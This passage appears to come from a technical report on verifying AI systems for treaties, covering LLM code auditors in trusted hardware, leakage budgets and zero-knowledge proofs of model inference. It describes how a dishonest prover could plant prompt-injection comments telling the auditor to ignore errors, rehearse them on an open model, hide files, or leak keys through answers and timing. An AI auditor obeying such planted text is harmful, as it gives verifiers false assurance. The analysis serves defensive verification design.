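| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it production quality or a prototype? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
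| Are its cryptographic functions all correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The unexpected answers to the first two questions seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. One codebase lacked the changes to the operating system that its paper described. Another failed the second question because it was missing its experiment scripts, which the paper said were in a different version of the code. The hashes showed which files the auditor had read, but not whether they were the right files.

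All 42 answers about the wrong papers were "no", so the auditor does not approve everything. But the mismatch is easy to notice, because a random paper describes a completely different system. Even with no wrong approvals in 21 codebases, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 13% at 95% confidence.

The last three questions don't depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same. Eighteen of the 63 changed, or 29%. Rowstron puts the share at under 20%, which is correct only if the 42 answers about the papers are also counted, for a total of 105. If each question has one right answer, at least one answer in each changed pair was wrong, which makes at least 18 errors in 126 answers, or one in seven. Rowstron regards the changed answers as borderline cases, which is reasonable for the question of whether code is a prototype but less so for whether the cryptography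 is correct.

Rowstron checked the answers by giving Gemini CLI, a coding tool, full access to the papers and the code. Nobody checked every answer by hand. Gemini CLI agreed with every answer to the first two questions but disputed 11 of the others, giving a different answer in eight cases and rejecting only the reasons in three. One codebase had passed as complete and tested even though Gemini CLI found its source files empty. In another case, the answer was right, but the verifier's summary said the code was mainly in Python and missed its tests in C++. Gemini CLI ran on the same model as the auditor and had the auditor's results, so the two may have shared some mistakes.

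An audit of Agentic Witnessing's own code gave a more encouraging result. A draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions, and the auditor noticed that the code did not yet include them. Finding that omission is much closer to checking a real safeguard than spotting the wrong paper is.

### Finding smaller mismatches

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how often language models notice mismatches between papers and their code. They collected 92 real examples, mostly in AI research, from users' complaints and attempts to reproduce results. They then gave 22 models the papers and the code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two models found 46.7% of the known ones.

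In a closer check of 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were valid. The main problem was missed mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider these especially serious because a miss gives false assurance, whereas a person can review a false alarm. Models did worst when the code did something the paper never mentioned. In a safeguard, this could be a hidden exception for certain customers. The models also missed more mismatches as the code got longer.

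*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) got better results on the same mismatches by dividing the work between agents. Some look in the code for what the paper describes, while others start from the code and check whether the paper describes what it does. With GPT-5.4, the agents together found 80.4% of the mismatches, compared with 58.7% for a single agent, and 94% of their combined reports were correct. Liu and colleagues still want people to make the final judgement.

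A verifier can use these rates to estimate how much a pass should reduce its doubt about a safeguard. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguard differs from its description, and that accurate descriptions always pass. A pass from an auditor that catches 47% of mismatches lowers that chance to about 6%, and a pass from one that catches 80% lowers it to about 2%.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that language models reason less accurately about time when events are further apart or there are more conditions. A language-model auditor may therefore be less accurate when checking a rule such as "no release until two tests have passed and a manager has approved the results" than when checking a simpler one.

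### Where the language model runs

The auditor can run its language model in two ways. In local mode, a small open model such as Llama-8B runs inside the TEE, and the prover's data never leaves it. In remote mode, the auditor sends what it reads to a more capable model run by a company such as Google or OpenAI. The company can see the data, but the auditor uses the prover's account, so any confidentiality agreement between the prover and the company applies. The verifier still sees only the auditor's answers.

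All of Rowstron's trials used remote mode, the less private of the two, so they did not measure how accurate a small local model would be. The test computer also had no suitable TEE, so the software imitated one.

Remote mode is a particular problem for AI developers. Auditing OpenAI's code with Google's model would send the code to a competitor. Using OpenAI's own model would avoid that, but OpenAI would then control the model that decides the verdict. The TEE's attestation would not help, because it covers the auditor's software and not a model running elsewhere.

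Rowstron expects developers to start running their leading models in TEEs for customers. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, suggests that this has not happened yet. It reports that Google's cloud service does not offer Gemini in a TEE, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document such a service.

### What 80 bits can reveal

The ceiling of 80 bits a session assumes that each of the 40 answers carries 2 bits. To get that much, a verifier would have to use the answers as a code, for example by asking the auditor to reply "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" depending on the next two binary digits of a secret key. If the auditor refused such requests and only "true" and "false" carried information, the limit would be 40 bits.

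Rowstron concludes that 80 bits a session is too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit key. This is correct for one session, but several sessions could reveal a key:

| Sessions | Maximum leakage | Unknown bits of a 128-bit key | Unknown bits of a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 bits | 48 | 176 |
| 2 | 160 bits | 0 | 96 |
| 3 | 240 bits | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 320 bits | 0 | 0 |

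An attacker who can test guesses, for example on an encrypted file, doesn't need to learn every bit of a key. Forty-eight unknown bits leave about 281 trillion possible keys, and a computer that tested a billion a second would try them all in just over three days. Sixteen unknown bits leave 65,536 possibilities, so three sessions are enough to recover a 256-bit key in practice. The limit in the ticket applies only to one session, but the prover issues every ticket, so it can keep a running total across sessions and verifiers.

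A developer can easily keep keys out of the files, but can't leave out a secret training method if the verifier needs to check the code that contains it. A choice among 256 techniques takes eight bits to convey, and a single session could reveal ten such choices.

A limit of 40 questions may also be too low for a thorough audit. In the trials with the right papers, seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions to settle all five points, and the longest used 54. If each audit counted as one session, a limit of 54 would cover all of them but raise the maximum leakage to 108 bits.

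Rowstron reports no measurements of how much a hostile verifier could extract. The self-audit included a question about whether the codebase contained evidence of an attempt to extract information. The verdict was that it did, but the attempt was basic and did not seem to check whether specific secrets leaked.

### What the 80 bits leave out

The limit covers the auditor's words, but not how long it takes to return them. Simple questions in the self-audit took between 16 and 126 seconds. A hostile verifier could try to exploit this by telling the auditor to read 30 extra files if a certain digit of a key is 1. If the verifier could tell four delays apart, each question would have 16 possible outcomes, and 40 questions could reveal 160 bits.

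Rowstron argues that random network delays protect remote mode. These delays would hide small timing differences, but probably not a deliberate delay of a minute. The fixed response time of 20 minutes would hide both, but the prototype does not implement it. With it, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas the audits of the 21 codebases took between about 20 and 91 minutes.

The encrypted log also leaks information. It contains all the data the auditor received, so its length shows roughly how much the auditor read. If the length could be anything up to 16 million bytes, it could carry almost 24 bits. Padding every log to the same length would prevent this leak. But the verifier could keep its copy for years, and if the prover's decryption key ever leaked, the log would reveal all the code in it. Giving the verifier only a hash of the log would avoid both problems, but then the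 prover could destroy the only copy.

The auditor has little room to hide bits in its signature, because its code is public and its scheme normally gives each message only one signature. However, the prover's countersignature covers the hash of the conversation, which the verifier can't predict. A verifier that already knew almost everything in the conversation could use this countersignature to test guesses about the rest. Adding secret random digits to the first hash would prevent this.

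Rowstron also checked the protocol with two formal verification tools. In the tools' models of the protocol, nobody could obtain the prover's files from the messages or forge a certificate. But this kind of analysis treats the files as a single secret that either leaks or stays safe, so it doesn't count the bits that leak through answers and delays.

### Files that mislead the auditor

A dishonest prover can use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the auditor in its files, such as a comment that tells it to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor can't avoid reading such text, and relies on deterrence. The prover has to plant the instruction before the audit starts, because the hashes prevent later changes. Once the auditor reads the file, the instruction is part of a record the prover has signed.

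The formal checks confirmed that the record would contain the instruction, but not that the auditor would resist it. The verifier can ask whether the files contain signs of prompt injection, but the model that answers is the one exposed to the injection. If the auditor uses an open model, the prover can also try instructions on its own copy until one works. Detection rates for ordinary mismatches are then a poor guide to whether the auditor will catch the prover, because the prover submits only code it knows will pass.

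Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a related system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They used a TEE to prove that a chatbot's developer had run a specific safety filter on each reply. Users could detect every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the reply or the signed statement. But one of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. Jin and colleagues warn that proving the filter ran does not prove the reply is safe.

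Hiding a file may be easier than planting an instruction, because the prover runs the search tool. Rowstron points out that the auditor can detect a file's omission from the search results if it later asks for that file. This check works against prompt injection, which succeeds only if the auditor reads the file. But a prover concealing a file wants the auditor never to open it, and if the auditor never does, the omission goes undetected.

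Random checks would help only partly. If the prover hides one file out of 5,000, an auditor that reads 1,000 at random has a 20% chance of finding it. Copying all the files into the TEE would be safer, because the auditor could run its own search. The largest codebase in the trials was only about 26 megabytes.

### What the log adds in a dispute

Suppose the verifier gets a verdict of "true" and later discovers that the safeguard never worked. It has a signed certificate and a copy of the log that only the prover can decrypt. A court could order the prover to decrypt the log, then check the recorded requests and replies against the signed hashes. If the prover had planted an instruction, its signature would make that hard to deny. An honest prover could use the log to show that it supplied the right files and that the auditor misread them.

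A cheating prover has a strong reason to refuse to open the log, or to say it has lost the key, and no court can readily compel a government that breaks a treaty. The parties could ask a third party to hold a spare key, but then the prover would have to trust that party with its code. Opening the log also harms an honest prover, because it reveals everything the auditor read, which the system was meant to protect.

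The hashes cover what the auditor requested and received, but the formula leaves out the auditor's written reasons. The auditor would have to sign those separately to prove that nobody changed them later.

### Plans that both sides sign

In Agentic Witnessing, the verifier chooses its questions during the audit. *Auditor in a box* describes a design in which the parties agree on the questions beforehand. They write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every program and prompt that will run, and the outputs. A TEE then carries out the plan with an open model, so a verifier can't add a question about a secret key halfway through. The last step can be an ordinary program that releases only one bit, whatever the language model writes.

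| | Agentic Witnessing | Jointly signed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The verifier, during the audit | Both sides, beforehand |
| Language model | Remote model in the trials | Open model in the TEE |
| Hardware in the prototype | Imitation TEE | Real TEE |
| What the verifier receives | Up to 40 answers a session and an encrypted log | Only what the plan allows |
| Remedy for a wrong answer | The prover can open the log | The prover can appeal inside the TEE |

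Rowstron suggests a compromise in which the prover approves each question before the auditor answers it. The verifier could still adapt its questions, but the prover's refusal to approve one might reveal information. *KNOX* (2026) addresses a similar risk for AI agents, that someone could later substitute a more permissive policy. Its TEE prevents this by signing each policy together with the instructions and regulations behind it. A plan signed by both the prover and the verifier would also show that both agreed to it.

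*Auditor in a box* proposes using plans for repeated audits of an AI company. A human auditor would visit the company, work out which questions matter and turn them into automatic checks. One check might report whether the company had trained a model on personal data. At one bit a week, it could reveal at most 52 bits a year, less than one session of Agentic Witnessing. The auditor would return from time to time to make sure the check still covered the company's real work, since a check on one training system reveals nothing about another that the company has hidden.

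The second application is verifiably scoped monitoring, the subject of *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*. AI companies monitor chats for dangerous uses, but a system that looks for bomb-making could just as easily look for political opinions. Some business customers therefore insist that the AI company keep none of their data, which makes it hard to spot a harmful request spread over several chats. With a signed plan, the company could store encrypted chats that only the TEE could read. The TEE would run only the searches the plan allows, and both sides would have to sign any change in scope.

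In an example plan, a language model first decides whether a proposed search is within the agreed scope. Later steps remove personal details and block results about groups that are too small. The signatures prevent either side from changing these rules, but the customer still relies on the model to apply them correctly. An AI company might get a forbidden search past the first step by describing it misleadingly.

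Appeals deal with false alarms. The party that triggered an alarm can submit more context or propose a follow-up question, and the TEE evaluates it under the signed rules. This spares an honest party from opening its files to a court and lets the parties make the test more sensitive. But each appeal produces another answer that must count towards the leakage budget. A dishonest party could also keep appealing until one appeal succeeded, so the designers suggest recording every attempt in a public ledger. When an appeal succeeds, a language model would add a few words about what had changed. Five tokens at 17 bits each could carry 85 bits, more than a whole session of Agentic Witnessing, so it would be safer to have the model choose from a short list of fixed reasons.

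Fixing the questions also makes it easier for the prover to rehearse, because it knows the exact prompt and has a copy of the model. If the prover committed to its files before seeing the questions, it couldn't tailor the files for the first audit. But if the same questions were used every week, it could prepare its files for the second audit.

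## Zero-knowledge proofs in place of a secure facility

Auditing rooms and trusted chips are necessary because the test has to run on a machine that can read the prover's files. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover can run the test on its own machine and send the verifier a file of numbers. The verifier checks this file on its own computer, without any of the verifier's devices handling the unencrypted files. Zero-knowledge proofs follow the same idea as the warhead comparisons with bubble detectors, but rely on algebra instead of physics.

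*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't convince an honest verifier of a false one, though in practice there is a tiny chance of error. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

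### From weights to a proof

Suppose the statement is "the model with this fingerprint gave this reply to this prompt". Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves such statements in roughly these steps:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It expresses the model's computation as equations between whole numbers.
3. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values.
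4. It generates a proof that the committed values satisfy all the equations.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments, the prompt and the reply.

Most of the equations are multiplications and additions, but rounding takes more care. To divide 1,234 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number, the prover supplies an answer, 77, and a remainder, 10, that satisfy 1,234 + 8 = 16 × 77 + 10. The prover must also show that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Otherwise it could claim an answer of 76 with a remainder of 26.

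The equations compare only remainders after division by a prime, which is about 2.1 billion in Sable. If the prime were 23, a cheat could claim that 5 × 5 = 2, because 25 and 2 leave the same remainder. Solberg therefore limits the range of every value so that no false equation can pass in this way.

The verifier can check a huge number of equations at once without seeing the values. Let e₁ be the difference between the two sides of the first equation, e₂ the difference for the second, and so on. If the prover is honest, all the differences are zero. In a simplified version of the check, the verifier picks a random number r and asks the prover to show that

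e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

If any difference is not zero, at most n − 1 values of r can satisfy this. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2 × 10³⁷ possible values, so with a million equations, a cheating prover would pass less than once in 10³¹ tries. Real systems use a related method called sumcheck, so that the verifier doesn't have to add up all the terms.

The prover must commit to its values before it knows r. The verifier can send r afterwards, or both sides can calculate it by hashing the commitments, which lets anyone check the proof later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover mixes in random numbers that hide the values but don't affect the result. Sable leaves this step out. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

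These proofs replace trust in hardware with mathematical assumptions. Sable's proofs rely on hash functions. *NanoZK* (2026) relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, the same kind of problem that hides the signer's number in an ElGamal signature. A large quantum computer could solve this problem. Some other systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

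Both sides also depend on software. A bug in the checking program could let a false proof through, and a bug in the proving program could leak secrets. But the verifier can write its own checking program and the prover can write its own proving program, so each side can control the software that protects it, which nuclear inspectors could never do with an information barrier.

### How a true statement can reveal too much

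A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except that the statement is true, so a badly chosen statement still leaks information. Suppose a prover proves that its model's accuracy on a test is above 80%. The verifier then asks for a proof that it is above 81%, and the prover refuses. If the prover refuses because it can't prove this, the accuracy is above 80% but no higher than 81%.

If the verifier had thought every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, the first answer gave it 2.3 bits of information and the refusal gave it another 4.3. Together they narrowed the accuracy to a range one percentage point wide.

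The prover could agree on a list of statements in advance and refuse to prove any others, whether true or false. Such a refusal would then reveal nothing. A missing proof for a statement on the list would still act as a fail, so the parties would have to count it in the leakage budget.

The statement also includes whatever the verifier needs to check it. If the prover supplied the model's answer to each test question, with a separate proof for each, the verifier could count the right answers and calculate the exact accuracy. To prove only that the accuracy is above 80%, the prover would need a further proof about the count that keeps the answers hidden.

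Even an honest prover may be unable to prove a true claim. Ordinary AI chips round fractions, while most proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and the two versions can give different replies. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that whether the prover fails then depends on hidden values inside the model. An attacker with enough queries can exploit any failure rate above zero. Suppose the prover uses one of two models, and certain prompts cause failures once in 1,000 tries with the first model and never with the second. If the prover uses the first, an attacker who sends 3,000 of these prompts has a 95% chance of seeing a failure and so identifying the model. Song aims for a failure rate below about one in a million.

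The proof file and the time it takes to generate a proof can also leak information. A dishonest prover can encode a message in the random numbers that hide the weights. This hardly matters for a company already connected to the internet, but it would matter for a sealed cluster that must not send out the results of secret work. The cluster's owner could generate the proofs elsewhere, from records that have already passed through the network taps.

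### How long proofs take

zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (a single run of the model over its input) on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) adds that generating the commitments took another 986 seconds. It repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token reply would need 18 days of proving and 23 days of commitments.

That estimate assumes a separate proof and new commitments for every token. In a language model, each token depends only on earlier ones, so a single pass can check a finished text. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used this to prove a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model, at 0.40 seconds per token. The paper reports that this was 767 times faster than zkGPT, a system published in 2025.

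In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights of a much larger model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The proving time for a single request comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way to verify models:

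| System | Model | Hardware | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | Next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096-token sequence | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 16,384-token sequence | 398 seconds |
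| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | One RTX 6000D GPU | 153 random samples of the computation | 450 seconds |

FlashProve can also handle 24 requests together, which lowers the average to about 9 seconds each. But its model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation than it would if the model used all of them. VerInf, an earlier system that Anthropic used for comparison, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

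Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Some of Sable's advantage comes from newer hardware, and Sable doesn't hide the weights. Proving is still far slower than running the model. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the whole-number model, so the two ratios have different baselines.

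### Proving only a sample

Cankaya's example fleet handles 17 billion requests a day. If each were a 4,096-token request to the model in Solberg's test, proving them all would take about 18 million GPUs running continuously. Proving 3,000 random requests a day would take just over three GPUs and cost $192, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request. As in the auditing room, the prover has to commit to all its records before it learns which the verifier has chosen.

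A prover can also save time by proving random parts of one computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this on models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. As with misreported records, k samples all miss errors in a share σ of the work with a probability of (1 − σ)ᵏ. But a prover that calculates the random choices by hashing its own commitments can change a commitment and try again in private. With Q tries, its chance of success is at most about

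Q × (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Song's design allows for a prover that makes 2⁶⁴ tries. It needs 105 samples in each of three groups, or 315 in total, to catch a prover that gets half the work wrong. Catching errors in a tenth of the work would take 2,073 samples in total. If a random number from outside limits the retries and the security target is less strict, 153 samples are enough to catch errors in half the work. In a treaty, the verifier could supply that random number after the prover commits.

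The default setting also lets a prover skip just under half the work every time and still pass. This may be acceptable for a customer checking whether a company has switched to a cheaper model, but it would be a serious weakness in a treaty, where the prover could use the time saved for forbidden work.

The sampling proofs that take the least computation reveal parts of the model. Anchuri and colleagues commit to a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then open a few of them at random, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a computation by the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each of Anchuri and colleagues' proofs contains some of the model's weights and internal values, so a prover with secret weights would have to limit the number of proofs.

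### What a valid proof leaves open

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. Song wants to hide the architecture as well and publish only upper limits on its size. The proof's size must then depend on those limits rather than on the model. Song's current design leaves hiding different architectures for later work and still reveals the rough dimensions of ordinary models, from which a competitor could estimate a model's size.

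The mismatch between whole-number arithmetic and ordinary chips also limits what a proof covers. Solberg reports that the top-ranked next token in FlashProve's version of its model differs from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure is 13.7%. At a rate of 6.8%, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 3% of the time, if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's version at every token.

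A provider could avoid this by giving customers the whole-number version, which need not be much worse. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test. FlashProve also offers a looser check that accepts some less likely tokens, but this would make it easier to substitute a similar model or hide a message in the choice of words. An auditing room with the right chips can replay the original arithmetic exactly.

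A proof may not cover the whole reply, either. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so a provider could remove a warning from the end. FlashProve also doesn't cover the random choices that most chatbots make between likely words. Sable covers both the stopping point and the random choices. Neither kind of proof shows that a reply is true, a limit that Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes for FlashProve. Exame adds that the proof comes after the reply, so a customer may already have acted on altered text.

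Proofs also don't cover work that the prover never committed to, such as training on undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such work as a separate task. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training, but a proof that one model was trained correctly would not rule out the training of a second model. Even for declared work, Song's proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but it doesn't show which chip ran it or when. The verifier still needs network taps to connect the proofs to real traffic.

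Equations can't determine whether a request was harmful or a safeguard was adequate. The prover could run an agreed language model on its secret files and prove that the model answered "true". This would replace the TEE but not improve the model's judgement. Long files would also be a problem. Sable's longest test would fit roughly 65 kilobytes of text, while the largest codebase in Rowstron's trials was about 26 megabytes.

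### Whether to rely on proofs now

The November 2026 results make Cankaya's eventual switch from auditing rooms to proofs look much closer. With random sampling, proving already adds little overhead, and it requires neither a guarded room nor a chip that both sides trust. Governments could start with modest domestic uses. For example, a regulator could check whether a company is serving an approved model, and an evaluator could check that customers get the model it tested, a check that Google DeepMind's pilot lacked.

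But none of these prototypes provides everything a treaty would need. FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles only 1,024 tokens and requires a model that uses only part of its network for each token. Sable handles longer texts but leaks the weights over time. The version of FlashProve-Next that produced the result in the table has no finished proof that it is zero-knowledge. Anthropic's team doesn't promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code match, and it doesn't maintain the code.

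A flaw in a proof system could also go unnoticed for years, because a forged proof that passes the check looks just like a genuine one. An auditing room is therefore the safer basis for a treaty in the near future, despite its cost and the need to guard it.

The parties could still prepare for proofs by choosing suitable commitments now. To link a proof to a network tap's hash without revealing the traffic, the prover must also prove the hash calculation. Solberg has built the equations for one common hash function, and proving them takes 2.8 microseconds per step. At 64 bytes per step, a 16-kilobyte request would add less than a millisecond of proving time. If the taps used such a hash from the start and the prover kept the plaintext, the verifier could ask for proofs of old records once the technology was ready.
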